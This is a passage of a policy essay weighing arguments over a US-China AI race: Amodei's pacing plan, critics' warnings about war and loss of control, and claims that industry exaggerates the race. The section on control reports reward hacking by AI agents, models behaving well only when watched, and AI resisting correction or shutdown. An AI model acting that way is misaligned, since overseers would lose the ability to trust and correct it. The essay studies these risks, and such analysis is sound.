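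In 2023 he had seen little sense in slowing down, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. But current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believed that if developers had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability, and used it for alignment work, they could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives independent evaluators lasting access to its models and training processes, much like an employee's. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify them.

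The lead limits how far the second step can go. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) summarizes the argument as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Bessent about the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead. He therefore starts from nearly the same premise about China as the people who want few rules, but disagrees with them about what to do with the American lead.

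The third step could remove the limit, since two countries that slow down together can slow by any amount. According to Kumari, Amodei wanted any agreement to have strong verification, or else to be narrow enough that cheating would not bring an existential military advantage. The options ranged from a ban on certain dangerous uses, through testing for acute risks and a global standards body, to limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement. He thought a general slowdown would be much harder to agree on because the incentive to break it would be enormous. Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* reports that he called the possibility that China would not slow down his "toughest dilemma". Altman and the other rivals who backed the essay did not address its proposals on China, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi*.

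### Five principles and a six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published a sequel with principles for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as at release. They would have to report serious incidents.
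- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and regulators could block the training, internal use or release of one that posed unacceptable risks.
- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help improve the next generation, except in safety work. An agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement.
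- Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying models beyond certain levels of ability until safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but he proposed no specific levels.

He wanted Congress to pair these rules with chip controls. He still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

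Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and had begun a 14-day version of the waiting period. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a field where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

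By those numbers, the lead looks short for the extra year or two Amodei wants for alignment work. If the lead is 6 to 12 months and China carries on at full speed, a slowdown that long would use up the whole lead at best and leave the United States 18 months behind at worst. Chip controls could lengthen the lead, and 12 to 24 months would roughly cover the slowdown. But Kumari reports that Amodei expects the controls to widen the gap over three to five years, whereas he fears a catastrophic swarm within one.

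A slower pace also shrinks the lead every year. If American companies developed at three-quarters of the speed they could manage while Chinese companies did not slow at all, the Americans would lose three months of lead each year, and a six-month lead would be gone in two years unless something replenished it. The loss may be smaller than that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers learn so much from American models that they would probably slow down too. Even so, a government that wanted to slow by exactly the amount of its lead would need to know how large the lead was, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

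Anthropic's delay doesn't test this argument. The American lead depends on whichever American company is ahead, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Anthropic gave up some of its own lead over its competitors, but the country probably lost little. This is a good reason for Amodei to want binding rules for the whole industry. The country would find out how much of its lead it loses by being cautious only if such rules applied.

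### Who profits from the controls

The commercial objection is that all three requests in the 2028 paper would help Anthropic's business. They would deny chips to its Chinese competitors, stop those competitors from copying its models and help American companies sell abroad. After the September essay, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). An opinion piece in The Daily Wire supports tighter chip controls but accuses Anthropic of using them to justify wider regulation that would entrench the company.

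Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine. But he objects that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, having told investors of a possible $30 trillion market. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Anthropic went public in November and released two more frontier models that month, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

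Anthropic can answer that it has made sacrifices too. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China, which Chhabra said no other frontier company had done. This loses it customers, although it also makes distillation harder. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but outsiders can't easily check this. The legislation he proposes is better evidence, because it would let regulators stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model and would leave the company liable for harm even if it had followed the rules. The rules would cover only frontier companies, so they would spare most small competitors, though not one about to reach the frontier.

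Statements from people with no reason to help Anthropic also support the case for the controls. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the problem was bans on chip shipments and had never been money. A Tencent vice-president said in 2025 that tighter controls would widen the gap in AI adoption in the short term. In September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" extraction from American models through distillation. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies use the technique.

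So the company's interest is not a good reason to reject its claim that controls lengthen the lead, but it is a better reason to doubt that a company with a lead will use it for safety. Karpf and Amodei agree about this more than their tone suggests. Karpf argues that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up, and Amodei wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

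### Whether a commanding lead speeds up the race

The other objection is that pursuing a very large lead could make the competition more dangerous. Anthropic hoped democracies would have a "commanding" lead by 2028. Bauschard argues that China could see this as a sign that its time to act is running out. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

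The Chinese response to the September essay suggests that the danger is real, at least for diplomacy. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and the Commerce Ministry took it as proof that Washington wanted technological hegemony. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the compute behind it. Amodei's plan doesn't really answer her question, since he wants China's help with the third step while enlarging the lead that makes China suspicious.

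A similar problem exists within the American industry. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other companies adopt a successful company's safety practices because recruits and customers ask for them. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore also drawing others into a race to superintelligence. Since Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place, Mowshowitz does not think the extra influence from leading justifies speeding up the field.

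Anthropic's best reply is Amodei's 2025 argument that controls widen the gap while requiring less acceleration at home. This is a real advantage over simply building faster. But controls do nothing to reassure Beijing. The 2028 paper also counts American revenue and financing as part of the lead, and companies get both largely by releasing better models.

The company also argues that Beijing will negotiate more seriously with a country that is far ahead. In late September 2026, less than two weeks after the attacks on Amodei's essay, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Controls evidently do not rule out all cooperation. But a hotline requires little of either side, and Trump had approved sales of better chips to China that year, so the hotline is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept from a government trying to get two years ahead.

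This case depends on how large a lead the United States would need to be cautious. If a few months of extra testing would be enough, it could take that time without seeking dominance. If Amodei is right that alignment needs another year or two, and China will not slow down as well, the lead he needs for safety is about as large as the lead most likely to alarm Beijing.

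## The case that racing for a lead is the greater danger

Some researchers agree that it would be bad if an authoritarian government dominated the world, but conclude that the United States should not race for a lead in AI. They think racing would make a war or an uncontrolled AI more likely, and that the winner would gain less than advocates of a race expect.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out much of this case in 2025 and returned to it in October 2026 with Matthew Rendall, a scholar of international relations. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a rival could overtake the United States, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman had already argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. Two of these three papers share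 authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if all three were independent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing fairly narrowly, as making it a country's main aim in frontier AI to reach AGI before anyone else. A racing country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. This definition fits Sacks better than Amodei, who wants to slow American companies too. So the critics' warnings about haste mostly don't apply to Amodei's plan, but their warnings about alarming a rival do.

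### What the winner would get

Advocates of a race expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't rule this out, but they doubt that arriving first would be enough. If AI improves in many small steps, a country whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The advantage would then depend on the size of the lead, and a lead of a few months may be only a step or two.

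They also give reasons to expect the gap to stay small. Catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward, partly because followers can use distillation. Spies can also steal the models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate the security of AI companies in 2025 at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means holding off the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. A country that still fell behind could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers. The leader would also need factories and time to turn its better software into drones and other weapons.

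The obvious objection is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could turn a small lead into a huge one. They answer that such fast progress also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, which would leave it with no advantage to use. That is a good reason to fear an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that the gap would stay small. The objection is also stronger than it was in 2025, since Amodei reports that AI increasingly helps build its successors.

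### Why racing would add to the risks

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Misaligned AI could seize power. A small group could use obedient AI to take over the world. A country could go to war to stop its rival from getting AGI. One disruption after another could weaken institutions until they collapsed. Finally, people could hand more and more decisions to AI, each time for sensible competitive reasons, until they no longer ran their own societies.

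Solving alignment would directly prevent only a takeover by misaligned AI. Dealing with the other dangers also takes laws, international agreements and public debate, all of which are slow. A race leaves less time for them and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

Advocates of speed reply that safety researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree, but use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to argue that the reply is incomplete. In this model, development is safe as long as the developer knows how to handle its most capable AI. Tests can warn that the next AI will be more capable than the developer can handle, but the warning is of little use if the race keeps the developer from stopping. Racing also leaves less time for research, since doubling the pace of development would halve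 the time researchers have with each generation of models.

This argument assumes that countries in a race sacrifice some safety for speed. That is plausible, but researchers still dispute how strong the effect is.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum combine these points by revising the scores in the prisoner's dilemma that makes racing look rational. As before, only the order of the scores matters.

| Version | Neither races | Lone racer | Country that holds back alone | Both race |
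|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 each | 4 | 0 | 2 each |
| With the added risks | 3 each | 4 | 0 | 1 each |
| With doubts about decisive advantage | 3 each | 3 | 0 | 1 each |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 each | 3 | 0 | 1 each |

Holding back becomes the better choice only in the last row, and only if the rival holds back too. In the row above it, a country loses nothing by racing, since it scores 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races. The conclusion therefore depends on raising the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, and the reason given for that change is the benefits of cooperation and perhaps of deterrence. Someone who doubts that Washington and Beijing would cooperate can accept everything up to that point and still want to race. Lowering the lone racer's score further could have made the case stronger, since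 a country racing alone can also lose control of its AI.

### How a lead could provoke a war

The simplest danger that Rendall and colleagues describe in their paper is that the United States might lose the race, since at most one country can win. If China is not yet racing, which is disputed, American policy could provoke it into a race that the United States then loses.

War is a more complicated danger, and it begins with what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. One state takes steps for its own safety, such as building up its army. Its neighbor can't be sure the army is only for defense, so it builds up its own. Both end up less safe, although neither wanted to attack.

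AI seems likely to make such suspicions worse. Governments can count missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure AI capability, and a hospital and an army can use much the same system. The two sides could therefore reach different conclusions about who is stronger, and go to war because both expect to win. Rendall and colleagues also worry that leaders in a crisis could have less time to decide and delegate more to AI, perhaps even the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

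A government that expects to fall permanently behind has a further reason to attack, as Bauschard warned of China. Suppose Beijing believed that in two years an American AI could disarm it, leaving it unable to damage American data centers or threaten retaliation, as it still could today. To choose war now, Beijing would only have to think it was better than being helpless later. American promises of restraint might not help much, because nothing would force the United States to keep them once it was dominant. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

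Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that such an attack would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. A cyberattack might not stop the rival's program, and bombing a nuclear power's data centers to stop what looks like ordinary computing would be an extraordinary risk. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A deliberate attack seems unlikely while the lead is only months, but it would be easier to imagine if Washington gained the lead of two years or more that some of its advisers want.

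In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that a slow approach to AGI would be less stable than a fast one. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which states don't know what their rivals can do, so faster and more open development could be safer. But speed and openness are hard to combine, because countries that are racing have strong reasons to hide their progress. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues that unrestrained competition itself risks disaster.

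### The trap in the argument for racing

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reason advocates give for America to build superintelligence first, that it gives a decisive military advantage, is also a reason not to race. The AI could give that advantage, they argue, only if it improved too suddenly for other countries to keep up and undermined their nuclear deterrents. A rival that believed this would see the American project as a threat to its survival and would have a strong reason to stop it by force.

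They consider three ways out:

- The rival might not realize what superintelligence means. Then it isn't racing, and America has no need to race either.
- America might hide the project. This seems unlikely, given the energy, buildings and people involved. Even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked secrets to the Soviet Union.
- The rival might think it can win. Then it may prefer racing to attacking, but the race has to be close, and the leader has no spare time for safety.

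Espionage creates a similar problem. China can keep pace if it can steal American research, but preventing the theft gives it more reason to use force.

The same reasoning applies to the risk of losing control of AI. An AI strong enough to defeat the armies of great powers would be strong enough to destroy the country that built it. A sudden leap in capability would also leave the least time to develop ways to control it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a loss of control is more likely, and would be worse, if the advocates are right about what superintelligence can do, though they don't estimate how likely it is. They add that whoever controlled such a system would have enormous power inside the United States.

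This is a strong argument against Aschenbrenner's version of the claim, but it applies little to the Action Plan, whose goal is mostly for America to have the largest AI ecosystem. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. A country can sell more chips and models than China without threatening to disarm it. But when officials describe losing the way Bessent does, they give their rivals the same reason to be afraid.

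### Could AI overcome nuclear weapons?

Much of this argument depends on whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. Aschenbrenner thinks it is, and Katzke and Futerman quote him calling the advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The feared methods include finding and destroying an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or building an impenetrable missile defense.

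The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He starts with North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger country could usually beat the weaker one. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Even huge economic growth from AI would not let a country safely invade a rival that could still destroy some of its cities.

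To change that, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of the rival's weapons or an almost perfect defense. Fearon thinks neither is likely, for several reasons:

- A first strike depends on thousands of steps going right at once, and nobody can test it beforehand. No AI, however capable, could give a reliable estimate of its chances.
- The defender has cheap countermeasures. It can add decoys, move weapons at random, and disconnect its command systems from outside networks.
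- Bombs don't have to arrive by missile. If smugglers can bring in large amounts of drugs, a government could bring in small nuclear devices and hide them near cities.

The attacker has to be confident of destroying nearly all of the defender's weapons, because the defender only needs to keep a few. This imbalance is the best part of Fearon's case, and greater intelligence doesn't obviously remove it. It also means that a leader who asks the AI whether a first strike would work needs to be very sure that the AI is aligned, since no one could test the plan and the leader would have to trust the AI's answer.

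Fearon is less convincing about AI far beyond human ability. He argues that we can't usefully discuss policy if we assume such AI could have any power that physics permits, and that racing for such powers wouldn't make sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could beat them. That is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to think a first strike would work. The think tank Foundation for American Innovation, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), also takes the opposite side from Fearon, and notes that military planners have long considered nuclear attacks meant to cripple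 an enemy's forces.

The time a government has to respond could matter more than either side's theory. Many of Fearon's countermeasures require a government to notice the danger and rebuild part of its forces, which it might manage in ten years but not in one. He admits that delays could matter in conventional war, where better targeting might help China early in an attack on Taiwan. He also admits that an AI able to disable an enemy's military networks could be a great advantage, at least temporarily. A lead could therefore be quite valuable even if it didn't let its holder dominate a nuclear power. The premise about lasting power has a weaker version, in which a lead brings some years of military or economic advantage, and present evidence supports that version much better than the strong one.

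If Fearon is right, the war that Katzke and Futerman fear would be a mistake, because the country that lost the race could still protect itself. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. The worst case might be that Fearon is right but governments believe Aschenbrenner, and so run the risks of a race for a prize that doesn't exist. Fearon thinks a planned attack is unlikely, and worries more that, in a crisis, each side will fear that the other will strike first.

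### What a lead is worth without control

A country that can't direct its most capable AI doesn't benefit from having built it first. Rendall and colleagues consider losing control of AI the most serious of the three dangers they describe, and the only new one, since an atomic bomb can't pursue goals of its own.

They explain how control could fail even if nobody wanted it to. Developers train AI by rewarding behavior they like, but a system can find ways to collect the reward that its developers never intended, as OpenAI's agents apparently did in July. Developers can also see what a system does but not why, so a model that behaves well because it shares their aims looks the same in training as one that behaves well because it is being watched. Even without being hostile, a very capable system might resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without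 being switched off.

Nobody knows how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey measured opinions about something that doesn't exist yet, and power-seeking AI would not necessarily win. But the result still means that the premise about control is too uncertain to ignore when deciding whether to race.

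Katzke and Futerman give an example of such a calculation that at first favors racing. Suppose America is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If America stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China builds it instead, which America considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead, despite the 10 percent risk to all of humanity.

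But the answer depends on probabilities that racing changes. If haste raised the risk of losing control from 10 percent to 25, America would do better to stop. And if American restraint made China less likely to build superintelligence, the 20 percent would fall. The example also assumes that going first removes the danger from China, which is true only if America gets a decisive advantage and keeps control of it.

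Aschenbrenner, like Amodei, would "cash in" part of the lead for alignment work. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would not attack first, that it would then accept American terms or be disarmed without intolerable losses, and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety. The last assumption looks doubtful under an administration that has shown little interest in whether superintelligence is aligned. When control is uncertain, the value of a lead depends on how much of that time its holder is willing to spend on solving the problem.

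### If the rival races anyway

The best reply to these arguments is that the United States can't end a race by leaving it. If China continued alone, it might gain whatever advantage there is. It might also take less care, and an AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would be as dangerous to Americans as one from an American laboratory. Evidence that few Chinese developers publish safety evaluations gives some support to this worry. Rendall and colleagues concede part of the point when they warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone.

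Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to. They think the case is unrealistic, because each country's choice affects the other's. If the United States raced, Chinese leaders would have a reason to race too, and American restraint would make them less likely to. That is sensible, but a government has to choose while it is unsure what its rival will do, and it would like to know how much trust is enough to justify restraint.

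The critics' models can't settle how trusting Washington should be, because nobody measured the scores they assign to each outcome. Katzke and Futerman, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, end with what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. In Katzke and Futerman's version, each country gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Taken literally, those scores mean that a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. With the final scores in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, the chance has to be more than one in three. The models do show that mutual racing remains a stable outcome even when both countries would prefer to avoid it.

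The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. If losing control to a machine is likewise worse than losing to a rival, America should hold back even if China doesn't, provided that its own restraint lowers the risk. Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the commission that told Americans they must win, warned in 2025 that officials might reason the other way and accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

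Those three proposed deterrence instead of a race. Each power would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, first through covert action and cyberattacks, and by bombing data centers only as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but they are unsure it is wise. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without huge data centers, and if cyber defenses improved, the threat would depend on missiles.

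They have more confidence in agreements that each side can check and that are backed by penalties such as sanctions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), to which Dung contributed, also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Any such agreement would have to let inspectors see enough to catch cheating without exposing military and commercial secrets.

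A country can help a rival with safety without first reaching an agreement. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have been dangerous for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing alignment methods with China in the same way. This would address the worry about a careless rival better than going faster, because it could make Chinese AI safer even if Beijing refused to slow down. But researchers would first have to find methods that work on much more capable systems, and Chinese developers would have to be willing to spend time using them.

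## The case that the race has been exaggerated by those who gain from it

Some researchers doubt that the United States and China are in a race, or soon could be, though most people on both sides of the argument about racing agree that they are. These researchers think Americans have partly created the race by talking about it, and that many of the people who talk most about the race profit from it. They mainly dispute the premise that a rival is seeking the same thing as the United States.

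### How talk could start a race

In November 2017, four months after China's government issued its AI plan, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh finished *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), a conference paper that distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. Either a race or talk of one could lead developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. A government that wrongly believes it is in a race will still hurry, and a rival that sees this may hurry too.

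The paper is five pages of reasoning about incentives and risks, so it can show that race talk might be dangerous but not how much harm it does. It also acknowledges that the talk reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a small pool of researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

Others soon made similar arguments. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, argued that the "AI arms race" narrative was a mistaken view of the risks and created new ones. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) warned that people who think in terms of national teams come to see ethical considerations as obstacles, though it also held that a race already existed in practice. In an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026), contributors argue that the accuracy of the race framing matters less than its ability to bring about a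 race.

There is only a little evidence that American talk of a race has pushed China to race. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 to master high-end chips, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), also fits, since it came after the American chip controls. But China's 2017 plan had already identified the lack of such chips as a problem and sought a first-mover advantage, so American talk may have strengthened these ambitions but did not create them.

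### What kind of fiction

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), writing that the story of a U.S.-China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). To support this, he compared how people in the West and in China talk about AI and examined who benefits from the Western version. He argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost nobody outside the West promotes the strong version of the story.

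Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He thought it plausible that AI would someday let the leading country make its advantage permanent, and he accepted that countries compete over AI as they do over other strategic technologies. He objected that Americans describe this ordinary competition as a sprint for permanent dominance, which China does not seem to have joined. Amadori and colleagues, who are sympathetic to him, note signs that both governments were becoming more interested, including a trillion-yuan Chinese investment in AI and robotics and reports that Beijing had warned AI leaders not to travel to the United States. Those signs are good evidence of strategic competition but weak evidence of a race to superintelligence.

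In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using China to justify it. This would help explain why companies cite China so often when they lobby. OpenAI can't easily tell Congress that a safety rule would make it lose to Google, because the rule would bind Google too. An American company that dislikes a rule therefore has a reason to mention China, whether or not China is racing.

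### What companies asked for

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors documented this kind of lobbying in "When the chips are down", an April 2026 working paper. Rendall and colleagues cite it as evidence that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. Much of its material also appears in Transformer's history, which one of the co-authors wrote. The evidence consists of testimony, advertisements, policy submissions, government contracts, donations and careers. It can show what people said and stood to gain, but not what they believed.

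An early case is Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in 2018, when Facebook was in trouble because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of its users. Zuckerberg warned senators that if they restricted American innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier he had been trying to win Beijing's favor, and had gone for a well-publicized jog around Tiananmen Square. He had an obvious interest in avoiding rules, but his warning had some basis, since Chinese companies were selling surveillance systems to dozens of countries within a few years. He made the argument again in August 2026, when he wrote of the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

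Defense companies cited competition with China to ask for money rather than for freedom from rules. In 2019 Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons and surveillance company Anduril, called for an American AI program modeled on the nuclear arms race, according to The Intercept (2019). Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

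Transformer lists the companies' contracts alongside these warnings. Palantir won Defense Department contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale got a $249 million deal in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. These figures show that both companies had a large stake in the argument, but not that the argument won them the contracts. Wang testified in 2023, after Scale's deal, and the military might have bought the companies' products without the warnings.

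In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale.

OpenAI has cited China to support an unusually wide range of requests. Its comments on the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, in connection with every policy it proposes, including faster construction of data centers, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data.

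Other campaigns have aimed more directly at regulation:

- In 2024 a website paid for by Andreessen's firm warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the AI race. Its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.
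- Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation ran advertisements saying "we can't let China get the upper hand", as Lawfare reports.
- Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

The argument sometimes doesn't depend on there being a race. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the assumptions that ran through them. One witness, the head of the AI company DeepMedia, cautioned against copying China's regulations because he thought a state-driven approach would harm the public. He used China as an example of bad regulation and did not warn that it would overtake the United States, so his point would stand even if China's AI were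 ten years behind.

Not everyone who uses this language needed companies to persuade them. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere. President Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead. Politicians also benefit from the argument. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks told Transformer. *Yellow Techno-Peril* argues that the arms-race story is deeply racialized, an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone's business interests.

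### The people and funders behind the chip controls

Profit is a weaker explanation for the 2022 export controls. Several people who worked on them had overlapped at the White House science office and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks and is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. According to Transformer, the foundation had also given OpenAI $30 million and had close links with Anthropic.

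Transformer discloses that its main funder is the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, which also supports the center where the article's author works. That gave Transformer a reason to go easy on the foundation, but it described the foundation's role anyway. The network it describes shows how a fairly small group could gain influence over policy, but not that the group exaggerated the danger for money. Many of its members seem to have worried about AGI well before Washington did, and on the available evidence they gained influence rather than contracts.

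Trump's advisers have closer ties to business. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen's firm, and Jacob Helberg, now a senior State Department official, has advised Karp. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman and Karp personally. But companies use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites it in favor of tighter chip controls, and Nvidia in favor of looser ones. Since the race can be used to support either policy, it does little to justify either, and each company needs a further argument about chips.

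### The missile gap

Americans had exaggerated a rival's strength before. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, which suggested that its rockets could carry warheads to American cities. In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that it would have 1,000 by 1961, and the United States 70. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on this "missile gap" in 1960.

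Kennedy won, and within weeks of the inauguration his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he saw no missile gap. In September 1961, using photographs from new spy satellites, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Even that was probably too high. The true number may have been four, and the United States was well ahead.

Several groups gained from the mistake. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, tended to give higher estimates than the Army and Navy. Democrats wanted to show that a Republican president had neglected the country's defenses. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gained too, and boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. But none of this required a conspiracy, because analysts had photographs of only part of a huge country and good reason to fear guessing too low.

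Later events support Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry. The United States kept building missiles after it learned that the alarm was false, and eventually deployed 1,000 of its new Minutemen. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for Soviet weakness. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had as many intercontinental missiles as the United States. The false alarm was only one cause of the buildup, but it helped to start a real arms race.

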